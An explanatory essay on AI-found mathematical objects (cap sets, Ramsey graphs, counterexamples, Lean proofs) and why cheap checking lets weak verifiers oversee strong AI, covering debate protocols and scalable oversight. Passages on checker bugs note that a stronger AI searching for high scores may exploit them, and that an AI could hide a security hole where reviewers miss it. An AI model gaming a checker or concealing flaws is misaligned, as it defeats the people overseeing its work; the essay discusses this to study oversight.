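# AI mathematics that can be verified by computing: explicit constructions, bounds and counterexamples

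## What does it mean to check an object instead of a proof?

Mathematicians usually have to support a claim with a proof, an argument that others read step by step before they believe it. Some claims can be settled more quickly with an object, such as a handful of numbers, a set of points, a graph or a formula, that anyone can check by running a calculation. Since 2023 AI systems have produced many such objects, which people can check even when they could never have found them. Some improve on old records in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, and one, from 2026, refutes the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomials.

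The practice is much older than AI. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, a paper two sentences long, reported what a direct search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time, had turned up:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler had conjectured that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another nth power. For fifth powers that means at least five. The equation makes do with four, so the conjecture is false. A reader can confirm this without knowing anything about the search:

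| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| 27⁵ | 14,348,907 |
| 84⁵ | 4,182,119,424 |
| 110⁵ | 16,105,100,000 |
| 133⁵ | 41,615,795,893 |
| Sum | 61,917,364,224 |
| 144⁵ | 61,917,364,224 |

A *witness* is an explicit object that settles a claim once someone has checked its properties, and a *checker* is the program that checks them. Here the witness is five whole numbers, and the checker needs about fifteen multiplications, three additions and a comparison.

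Checks like this catch mistakes that have nothing to do with the mathematics. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, describes coming across the equation in a 1970 paper on computers in mathematics, where a misprint had turned 84 into 85. He typed the numbers into his computer and found that the two sides differed by 254,933,701. He noticed afterwards that he could have seen the error by eye, since one side was odd and the other even. Hayes also gives a near miss, 30⁵ + 69⁵ + 82⁵ + 86⁵, which comes within 43 of 100⁵, or ten billion. The two sides look equal when rounded to eight digits, but exact whole-number arithmetic shows that they differ.

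### Existence claims and universal claims

An *existence claim* has the form "there is an object such that ...", and one witness proves it. A *universal claim* has the form "for every object ...". No number of examples that satisfy it will prove it, because the next one might fail, but a single failure, called a *counterexample*, refutes it. Euler's conjecture was the universal claim that every attempt with too few powers fails. Its negation is the existence claim that some attempt succeeds, so five numbers were enough to refute the conjecture.

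Lander and Parkin's announcement contains one claim of each kind. They gave the equation and also called it the smallest instance. The second claim is universal, because it means that no smaller combination works. The five numbers are no evidence for it, so a reader has to trust the search or repeat it.

The difference grows with the size of the search. Braun (2026), in *The fourth known primitive solution*, reported another case of four fifth powers adding up to a fifth power:

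719115⁵ + 1331622⁵ + (−1340632)⁵ + 1956213⁵ = 1956878⁵

"Primitive" means that the five numbers share no common factor, so the solution is not a scaled-up copy of a smaller one. The search made 5.4 × 10¹⁸ tests and took roughly 10.5 million processor-hours over nine months, or about 1,200 years on a single processor. Checking the result takes the same few multiplications as in 1966, on longer numbers. The solution is a witness for the claim that the equation has a fourth primitive solution when negative numbers are allowed. It is not another counterexample to Euler's conjecture, which is about positive numbers, because one of its terms is negative.

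Braun also claims to have covered certain ranges completely. Memory errors and faulty hardware can make a program skip a solution, so he designed the search to encounter each solution with four different terms at least three times. This precaution supports the claim that the search missed nothing, but the equation itself doesn't need it, because its two sides are equal regardless of how reliable the processors were.

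A search that finds nothing neither proves nor disproves a claim. Hayes noted in 2014 that nobody had found five sixth powers, or even six, that add up to a sixth power, but this does not prove that none exist.

### Constructions and bounds

In many of the problems where AI systems have done well, the goal is to find how large, small or dense something can be. The witness in such a problem is a *construction*, an object built to be as extreme as possible. For example, a valid set of 50 points proves that the largest valid set has at least 50, which is a *lower bound* on the maximum. Proving an *upper bound* of 50 requires showing that no larger set is valid. For a minimum, a construction gives an upper bound instead. A delivery route of 90 kilometers proves that the shortest route is at most 90 kilometers, but there might still be a route of 80. In both cases, proving the *opposite bound*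 means proving a universal claim, that nothing better exists.

Ramsey numbers are a good example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with some pairs joined. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of vertices at which every graph must contain either r vertices that are all joined to one another or s vertices with no joins among them. If five people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbors, then no three all know one another and no three are all strangers. Anyone can confirm this by checking the ten groups of three, so R(3, 3) is at least 6. Proving that it is exactly 6 requires showing that each of the 32,768 ways in which six people might or might not know one another includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers.

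*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised nine lower bounds of this kind with the help of AI. One of them, R(3, 13), went from 60 to 61 after a suitable graph with 60 vertices was found. Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prove upper bounds, because no single example can show that no suitable graph exists above some size. Checking an example can also take a lot of computation. A graph with 60 vertices has about five trillion groups of thirteen vertices, and a checker that looked at each in turn would be slow. Sensible algorithms avoid most of that work, and Nagda and colleagues found that counting was not a bottleneck at these sizes.

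### The smallest cap set

Cap sets come up repeatedly in this area. The smallest interesting case uses the nine points whose two coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. We add points coordinate by coordinate modulo 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 3, so 1 + 2 gives 0 and 2 + 2 gives 1. A *cap set* is a collection of these points in which no three different points sum to (0, 0).

Davis and Maclagan explain in *The Card Game Set* that three different points of the three-by-three grid sum to zero exactly when they lie on a line, if lines may leave the grid at one edge and come back in at the opposite one. So the problem is to mark as many squares of a tic-tac-toe board as possible with no three in a line, including lines that wrap around.

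Try (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Four points contain four triples:

| Triple | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

None of the sums is (0, 0), so this is a cap set, and the largest cap set among the nine points has at least 4 points. The table does not rule out a larger one.

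No fifth point can be added to these four. Adding (2, 2), for instance, makes a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the sum (3, 3) leaves remainders (0, 0), and each of the other four points fails in a similar way. This shows only that these four points cannot be extended, and a different set of five might still work. With three coordinates, assuming that a cap set is the largest because it cannot be extended gives a wrong answer. The eight points with coordinates 0 and 1 form a cap set to which none of the other nineteen points can be added, yet a cap set of nine exists.

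The maximum for the nine-point board is 4, but showing this takes an argument. Davis and Maclagan suppose that five points form a cap set. The board splits into three horizontal lines, none of which can hold more than two of the five, so the lines hold two, two and one. Four lines of the board pass through the lone point, p, and one of them is its horizontal line, which contains none of the other four points. Those four must therefore lie on the remaining three lines through p, so two of them share one of these lines. Those two and p make three in a line, a contradiction. A reader can follow this proof in a minute, but checking the table of sums requires only addition.

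With more coordinates, proving that an example is the largest possible becomes much harder than checking the example. In *Game. SET. Line*, Austin (2015) explains the case of four coordinates using the card game SET. Its 81 cards have four features with three possible values each, and a "set" is a line. He shows a hand of 20 cards without a set. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so the hand can be checked by going through its 190 pairs and confirming that the completing card is missing each time. Proving that 20 is the maximum means excluding every hand of 21, and there are more than 13 billion billion of those. The mathematician Giuseppe Pellegrino proved it by mathematical argument around 1970. Much later, a program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth did it in three minutes on Austin's laptop, using the symmetries of the deck to avoid most of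 the cases. According to a poster from Ohio State University (2025), the maximum is known only for up to six coordinates, where it is 112.

### Finding is hard, checking is cheap

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can write answers, proofs and computer code on request. Its output may be fluent but wrong. A *search loop* deals with this by running the model many times and checking the results. The model writes a short program, the computer runs it, and the checker scores the object it produces. The best programs then go back to the model with a request for something better. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) introduced the search loop FunSearch, which found record cap sets in larger dimensions. In the loop that Nagda and colleagues used for Ramsey numbers, a program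 scores −1 if its main graph breaks the rules, however good the model's idea sounds. If the graph is valid, the program's score is the graph's number of vertices, doubled if the graph ties the record and quadrupled if it beats it.

A *formal proof* avoids the same weakness in a different way, by spelling out an argument in a language such as Lean, strict enough for a computer to check every step. Formal proofs can establish universal claims, which makes them far more general than witnesses. For example, R(4, 5) = 25 has a formal proof, including the upper bound, which no single graph could show. For some universal claims, a computer can also produce a certificate, which is checkable data showing that nothing better exists. But a person or an AI system has to write out the whole argument for a formal proof. A witness needs no argument, and it is just as valid if the model found it through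 bad reasoning or luck.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference in difficulty between finding an object and checking it the generator-verifier gap. The paper collects 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers must be explicit objects such as numbers, polynomials, sets or graphs, so that a program can check the answers without an expert reader or a formal proof. Unsolved problems have no answer key, but the program can still check whether a proposed construction or counterexample is correct.

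This is why people call such mathematics easy to supervise, and it matters beyond mathematics because capable AI is in general hard to supervise. Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the term in 2016 meant making good use of limited human oversight in training. Later definitions focus on supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as getting a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably.

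Progress on the general problem has been modest. Bowman and colleagues had people work on hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and these people did better than the assistant alone or people without help. But they still had to judge which of the assistant's statements to believe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do use AI to oversee other AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the people in charge may then struggle to verify the oversight. To check a cap set, the supervisor only has to add up triples of points, and the amount of work doesn't depend on how capable the system that proposed the points is.

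## Why can a simple program supervise a much stronger AI here?

Computer scientists sort questions by how much time or memory a program needs to answer them. They call a program *polynomial-time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time program can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which such a program can confirm a "yes" when given a short witness.

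Suppose the question is whether a graph has k vertices with no joins among them. Finding them may mean trying an enormous number of groups. If someone names k vertices, though, checking them only means looking at each pair. In general, a family of questions is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that, for every question q,

the answer to q is "yes" exactly when some short x gives V(q, x) = 1.

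"Short" means that the length of x is at most a fixed power of the length of q. "Exactly when" means that every true "yes" has a witness that passes, and that no string passes for a false claim. Logicians call the second property *soundness*, and supervision depends on it. Soundness holds whether x comes from an honest mathematician, a liar, a coin toss or an AI far more capable than its supervisors, because V's only inputs are q and x, not who produced x or how.

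Students of differential equations also rely on checking the answer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that courses teach solution techniques without justifying them, but anyone can verify a solution by substituting it into the equation.

A checker's soundness doesn't depend on witnesses being hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, so that for some questions a witness is easy to check but hard to find. If P and NP were equal, the checker would be just as reliable, and people would only have less need of a strong AI to search for witnesses. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, limited how fast any algorithm could solve one standard NP problem. Checkers remained just as reliable after October 2026, when, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI released an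 AI-generated disproof of the hypothesis.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, asked how much a weak judge could decide with help from very strong AI systems. In their theoretical model, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H and gave the AI systems unlimited computing power.

| What the AI systems do | Form of the claim | Class |
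|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One supplies a witness x | there is an x with H(q, x) | NP |
| One supplies x, a rival replies with y | there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two rivals take turns, for a polynomial number of turns | there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ ... | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class in the table includes the ones above it.

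To verify the 60-vertex Ramsey graph from the previous section, a checker working alone has to rule out every forbidden group, whether three vertices that are all joined or thirteen with no joins between them. In a debate, Alice would present the graph and Bob would try to name a forbidden group, so the judge would have to look at no more than 78 pairs of vertices. But the judge would then depend on Bob. If he overlooked a forbidden group, a bad graph would win, whereas a checker that examined every group would catch it.

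Longer debates can settle claims that seem too hard for a weak judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some large number, such as a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

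The theorem behind the last row of the table assumes that both sides play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these comparisons "analogies only" and say that the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which experiments have to test. In their own small experiment, two agents revealed only six pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

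Later work found problems with the assumption of perfect play. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the honest side in the original scheme might need an exponential number of steps to make its case, and they design protocols in which it needs only a polynomial number. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest side builds a chain of reasoning so long and complicated that the honest side can't find a short rebuttal, even though the conclusion is false.

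Checking a witness needs none of this. It works without a skilled opponent, even if the AI that supplies the witness is dishonest. The theory is still idealized, because it assumes that H is correct and treats a polynomial-time check as feasible. "Polynomial" describes only how running time grows, so such a check may take too long in practice.

### Is checking easier than finding in general?

People may not be able to supervise strong AI on most tasks, even though judging work seems easier than doing it. Wei's 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, calls this difference one of the most important ideas in AI, with sudoku as a standard example. Its "law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Cap sets meet all the conditions for easy verification listed in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of the essay by NOTA6 (2026): an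 objectively right answer, and a check that takes seconds, works on many candidates at once, contains little noise and ranks the candidates by quality.

Wei doesn't say that checking is always easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Critics of the broader intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one think it comes from looking at NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. Anyone can write a one-line program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

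A supervisor does not have to accept every program. They can ask for one that comes with a proof that it halts, and send back anything they can't follow. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what the finder has to provide. For example, it may be infeasible to confirm that the product of two large primes has exactly two prime factors given only the product, but it is easy if the factors are supplied too.

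This works less well for a claim like "this software has no security holes", which covers every possible attack. A second AI could help by finding a hole, since a demonstrated attack is easy to confirm. But if nobody reports one, either there are none or the reviewers missed them, and an AI that wanted to hide a hole would try to put it where reviewers would miss it. The supervisor then has to judge the whole claim without any evidence that a simple program could check to confirm it.

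I think both sides are mostly right about different questions. Mathematical constructions support Wei's side about as strongly as anything could. But they provide very little evidence about other work, because researchers picked these problems for having a reliable checker that takes little compute. We can't infer from a program's ability to test a cap set whether a person can judge a business plan, or an AI's account of its own intentions.

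### What the supervisor still has to trust

Relying on the checker still means trusting some things, including the translation of the question into code. On the nine-point board from the previous section, the largest cap set has 4 points. Suppose a programmer forgets that lines may wrap around the edges and tests only the eight ordinary lines of tic-tac-toe. The checker will then run exactly as written but accept a set of six points, everything except one diagonal.

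The checker can also have a bug. Suppose it goes through every three entries in a list of points but never tests whether the entries are different. If someone lists each of the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) twice, no three entries sum to zero, and the checker reports a cap set of size 8. The AI's skill is irrelevant only if the checker is sound. A stronger AI makes a bug like this more dangerous, because it is more likely to find the bug while searching for high scores.

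Rounding can make a false equation look true, as it did with Hayes's near miss with fifth powers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, some problems ask for an exact formula for a number, and the checker compares the formula's value with a reference value to at most 20 decimal digits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a match isn't a proof and call such answers high-confidence conjectures. The benchmark also uses a language model to screen answers for forbidden shortcuts, so that step is only as reliable as the model.

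Finally, the conclusion may cover more cases than the object that was checked. The Jacobian counterexample, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as short enough for a social media post, is a function in three dimensions, but it also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension. A very short argument proves this by adding coordinates that the function leaves unchanged. A result that extends a finite witness to infinitely many cases in this way is a *reduction theorem*. Some reduction theorems are much harder to prove, and rechecking the witness won't reveal a mistake in one.

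People can inspect all of this before the AI begins its search. For a cap set, this is perhaps a page of code and a definition.

### Formal proofs as witnesses

The same theory covers formal proofs. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, such a proof is the witness, and the checker is Lean's *kernel*, the part that tests whether each step follows from the rules. Again, the check works even if the AI that wrote the proof was dishonest or lucky.

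The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records one, fixed in July 2026, that allowed a malicious program to get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. But the larger difference from checking a cap set is in translating the mathematical statement into code. A reader needs only a minute to compare "no three different points sum to zero" with the code that tests it. A research-level theorem may depend on dozens of definitions, each built on others, and a mistake in any of them can produce a correctly proved statement that differs from the intended theorem.

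A tool called comparator reduces how much a person has to read to check a formal proof. One project listed on Reservoir formalizes a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A short file in the project contains the theorem statement, written using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. Comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that statement from the standard axioms, so a person only has to read the statement and decide whether it is the right one.

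Readers also have to check how much of a paper the Lean code covers. Six OpenAI papers dated December 4, 2026 give infinitely many counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard notion of smoothness. The Lean proof covers one of them, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the others.

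In OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mismatch was in the argument. A team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The paper may therefore explain a different proof from the one that was checked.

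### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the whole numbers under addition. Mathematicians can build a *group von Neumann algebra* from any group. This algebra of operators keeps some information about the group and may lose the rest. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that if a group is ICC (every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates) and has Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity, then no different group has the same algebra.

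OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, included an AI-generated disproof by counterexample, using a pair of different groups with the same algebra. Each of the ten results came with a Lean proof, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the repository contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

In September a paper on PhilArchive, a philosophy archive, declared the disproof invalid. Its abstract, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and finding two independent failures. The paper came with its own Lean proofs, also without any "sorry", and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

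Two Lean proofs thus seemed to support opposite conclusions. Unless Lean's kernel has a bug or its axioms are contradictory, Lean can't have accepted proofs of two contradictory statements, so at least one of the statements did not mean what its author thought. Counting "sorry"s doesn't reveal that kind of mistake, so someone has to compare the definitions in the code with the mathematics.

The conjecture's status no longer depends on OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives another explicit pair of groups, found mainly by AI systems under Zhou's guidance. Shuoxing Zhou had a draft proof by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean checked only parts of the written argument, and Zhou takes responsibility for all of it. The paper also explains why both constructions work.

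Two groups with four elements each illustrate the idea. Both consist of the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the first group, numbers are added with carrying, and anything carried past the left-hand digit is dropped, so 01 + 01 is 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. In the second, numbers are added without carrying, so every element added to itself gives 00. The groups are different, but they have the same von Neumann algebra, which consists of lists of four complex numbers multiplied entry by entry.

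These groups are finite, so Connes's conjecture doesn't apply to them. OpenAI's construction uses the same loss of information inside much larger groups. One group has elements of order four, meaning their fourth power is the first to equal the identity, and the other has none, so they can't be the same group. Zhou keeps the corresponding part of the group fixed and changes how the rest of the group acts on it.

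*Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper hosted by Anthropic, gives a third explicit pair. The pair can be defined in a few lines, but no short program can test it the way one can test a cap set, because the groups are infinite and each required property needs a proof. A reader can check one step by hand by counting the vectors at which a certain formula is zero. The count is 9 of 15, while the alternative would require 8 or none. Other steps rely on published theorems about infinite groups of matrices, so checking the proof still takes an expert even though the pair is completely explicit.

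So the objection's conclusion fails even if it was right about OpenAI's code, and Zhou's account gives good reason to think it was also wrong about the construction. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists the conjecture as disproved. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, formalizes Zhou's counterexample but takes some of the results it needs as assumptions. The counterexample does not apply to a narrower conjecture, about groups called higher-rank lattices.

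## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets, and what was checked?

The recent run of AI-made constructions began in December 2023 with FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. Its language model wrote short pieces of code rather than proposing cap sets directly, and an ordinary program used each piece to build a cap set and count its points. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports two main cap set results, a record set in eight dimensions (where each point has eight coordinates) and a better bound on how fast cap sets can grow as the number of dimensions rises. A simple program can check the eight-dimensional set completely, but the growth bound also relies on a theorem.

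### The search loop

The user writes an evaluation function, which takes the number of dimensions and returns the size of the cap set that a candidate program builds. The user can also supply a *skeleton*, the part of the program that stays fixed. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy algorithm. It gives every point a priority, then repeatedly adds the remaining point with the highest priority to the set and removes every point that would complete a line with two chosen points, until no points are left. The language model writes only the *priority function*, which computes a point's priority from its coordinates.

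The first priority function returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. On the nine-point board, it picks (0, 0) and (0, 1), which rules out (0, 2). It then picks (1, 0), which rules out (2, 0) and (2, 2), and finally (1, 1), which rules out the other two points. The result is the same four-point cap set as before. In eight dimensions, this rule picks the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, so finding a larger set requires a better order.

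FunSearch looks for one by repeating these steps:

1. It picks two earlier priority functions from its pool, favoring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of an empty version 2.
3. The language model writes the rest of version 2. It makes four attempts at each prompt.
4. An evaluator runs each attempt inside the skeleton, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets. It throws away code that crashes, runs too long or gives invalid output.
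5. The surviving programs join the pool with their scores.

The pool is divided into ten separate "islands", and both programs in a prompt come from the same island. This keeps one mediocre idea from dominating the search. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs have the lowest scores and restarts each with a good program from one of the other five. A typical experiment used 15 samplers, which ran the language model, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. The published results took on the order of a million samples.

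The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code but not on these problems. The researchers believed it used little of the problem's context, and described it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. The rest of the system mattered a great deal. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes tests on a related problem in which a complete solution has 3,003 elements. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs. It never found one without the skeleton, or when every prompt contained only the starting program. The model mattered too. With random edits in its place, the search was still at least 240 elements short after more than 50 million programs.

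Cap sets suit this method because the evaluator is fast and its score shows which of two failed attempts came closer. The researchers thought proving theorems fell outside its scope because it was unclear how to usefully score an unfinished proof. Later systems such as AlphaEvolve use a similar loop with stronger models.

### Checking the 512 points

Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) expresses the existence of a larger one as the claim that some set of more than 496 of the space's 6,561 points is a cap set. FunSearch found one with 512 points, but in only four of 140 runs.

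Checking every group of three points would mean going through 22,238,720 groups. It is quicker to go through the pairs, as with a hand of SET cards, and work out the point that would complete each pair's line. If the two points have the same entry in some coordinate, the third has that entry too. If their entries differ, the third has the remaining value. For example, the set contains these two points:

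(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1)

The third point on their line is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1). It has one zero, but every point in the set has no zeros, three zeros or four zeros, so this point is not in the set.

For each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs of points, a checker computes the third point that would complete a line and looks for it in the list. If none of these third points is in the list, the list is a cap set. The checker must also confirm that the 512 points are all different and that every entry is 0, 1 or 2. A laptop can run these checks almost instantly.

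FunSearch's own evaluation function returns the length of the finished list without running this check on it. It relies on the skeleton to have struck out every forbidden point along the way. This is safe if the skeleton is correct, because a bad priority function can make the set smaller but not invalid. The researchers wrote the lines that strike out points, and the language model was not asked to change them. Anyone who doesn't trust those lines can check the 512 points independently.

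The researchers also used patterns in the points and the code to write a short explicit description of the set. The skeleton had listed the points in order of priority. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries each, and the last 128 had five. In the code, a point's priority depended on whether certain pairs of coordinates matched, such as the second and the eighth. The resulting description resembles a known construction of the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

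None of this shows that 512 is the maximum. Checking all the candidate sets is infeasible because their number has more than 700 digits.

### How a list of words gives a bound for every large dimension

Mathematicians care more about how the maximum size of a cap set grows as the dimension increases than about its value in any single dimension. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has cₙ points, the *capacity* is the limit of the nth root of cₙ as n grows. It is roughly the factor by which the maximum size grows with each added dimension.

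Any finite cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. Joining the coordinates of every point in one cap set to those of every point in another produces a larger cap set in more dimensions. A cap set of s points in n dimensions can therefore be combined with copies of itself to give sᵏ points in kn dimensions, so the capacity is at least the nth root of s. The 112 points in six dimensions give a lower bound of 2.1955. FunSearch's 512 points in eight dimensions give only 2.1810, so the new record didn't improve the capacity bound this way.

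Yves Edel built on earlier work to find a better way to combine cap sets, which *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) developed further. The method starts with three cap sets, A₀, A₁ and A₂, in the same number of dimensions. Three points must never sum to zero if two come from A₀ and the third from A₁ or A₂, or if one comes from each set. In six dimensions, some sets of 12, 112 and 112 points, respectively, meet these conditions.

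A *word* made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 says how to combine them. The word 102, for instance, means joining a point of A₁, a point of A₀ and a point of A₂, which makes 18 coordinates. A collection of words of equal length is an *admissible set* if it meets two conditions:

- For any two words, each has a 0 in some position where the other does not.
- For any three words, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two 0s and one other digit.

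By the reduction theorem, the points made from all the words of an admissible set together form one cap set. To see why, suppose three different points made this way sum to zero, and therefore sum to zero in every block of six coordinates. If all three come from one word, this is impossible because A₀, A₁ and A₂ are cap sets. If two come from one word and the third from another, there is a block where the first word has a 0 and the other doesn't. That block contains two points from A₀ and one from A₁ or A₂, which can't sum to zero. If they come from three different words, the condition on triples guarantees a block with one of the forbidden sums.

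In one simple family of admissible sets, each word has a single 0, with 1s before it and 2s after it. For length three, the words are 022, 102 and 110, whose second digits are 2, 0 and 1, as required. There are ten such words of length ten. Applied to the six-dimensional sets, each word gives 12 × 112⁹ points in 60 dimensions. The total is 120 × 112⁹, about 7% more than the 112¹⁰ points from ten copies of the 112-point set. This raises the lower bound on the capacity from 2.1955 to 2.1980.

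FunSearch searched for larger admissible sets with the same kind of loop, adding words instead of points. Tyrrell writes I(m, w) for an admissible set of words of length m with exactly w nonzero digits, where every choice of positions for the nonzero digits occurs once. If A₁ and A₂ are the same size, the resulting cap set has

C(m, w) × |A₀|ᵐ⁻ʷ × |A₁|ʷ

points. Here C(m, w) is the number of ways to choose w positions out of m, and |A₀| is the number of points in A₀. FunSearch found an I(12, 7), which has C(12, 7) = 792 words.

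Getting a good bound from it takes two rounds. The first applies the single-zero words of length seven to the six-dimensional sets. This gives a new A₀ with 7 × 12 × 112⁶ = 84 × 112⁶ points in 42 dimensions, and the new A₁ and A₂ have 112⁷ points each. Tyrrell proves that these three sets also meet the starting conditions. Applying the 792 words to them gives a cap set in 12 × 42 = 504 dimensions with

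792 × (84 × 112⁶)⁵ × (112⁷)⁷ = 792 × 84⁵ × 112⁷⁹

points. The 504th root of this number is about 2.2184, which beat Tyrrell's own record of 2.2180.

The number of points has 175 digits, so nobody could list them or check every pair. A computer can check the list of 792 words by confirming that no two words have their zeros in the same places, then testing about 82 million groups of three words. The rest of the claim depends on the six-dimensional sets and the reduction theorem, which people proved without FunSearch.

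### The symmetry that people found in the code

Tyrrell had found admissible sets with a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. To make the search manageable, he added extra restrictions based partly on what he called educated guesswork. The FunSearch team tried a similar approach on I(12, 7), running 1,024 copies of a solver for at least 50 hours each, but it failed even with Tyrrell's restrictions.

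FunSearch had produced a program as well as a list of words, and the researchers wanted to know how the program worked. They ran FunSearch on it again, this time subtracting a millionth of a point from the score for each word a program left out but gave a higher priority than some word it included. The penalty was too small to outweigh even one extra word in the set, but it favored programs whose priorities described the set more closely.

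The new program was longer, but its pattern was easier to see. It treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, such as the first, fifth and ninth. Rotating the digits within a group, so that 0, 1, 2 becomes 2, 0, 1, did not change a word's priority. The set might have lacked this symmetry, because the skeleton skips words that would break the rules. The researchers checked the set and found it was symmetric too.

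Three of five runs found a complete I(12, 7) set, and all three sets had the symmetry. This was surprising because fewer than 1% of all possible I(12, 7) sets have it. The researchers think FunSearch's bias towards short programs helps explain the result, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe.

They then guessed that large symmetric sets also exist for longer words, and rewrote the skeleton to look only for those. For words of length 24, this reduced the candidates from 3²⁴, about 282 billion, to 7⁸, about 5.8 million, even before fixing the number of nonzero digits. The guess needed no proof, because if it had been wrong, the search would have found nothing good, and any invalid set would still have failed the check.

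| Admissible set | Words | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| I(12, 7) | 792 | 2.2184 |
| I(15, 10), symmetric | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| Length 21, 15 nonzero digits, incomplete | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| Length 24, 17 nonzero digits, incomplete | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

"Incomplete" means that some choices of positions are missing, which makes the bound lower than it could be but still valid. The symmetry also makes the check easier. The largest set has more than two quadrillion groups of three words, but a second theorem, in the paper's supplement, shows that it is enough to test one representative of each family of rotated words, and a family can have as many as 2,187 words.

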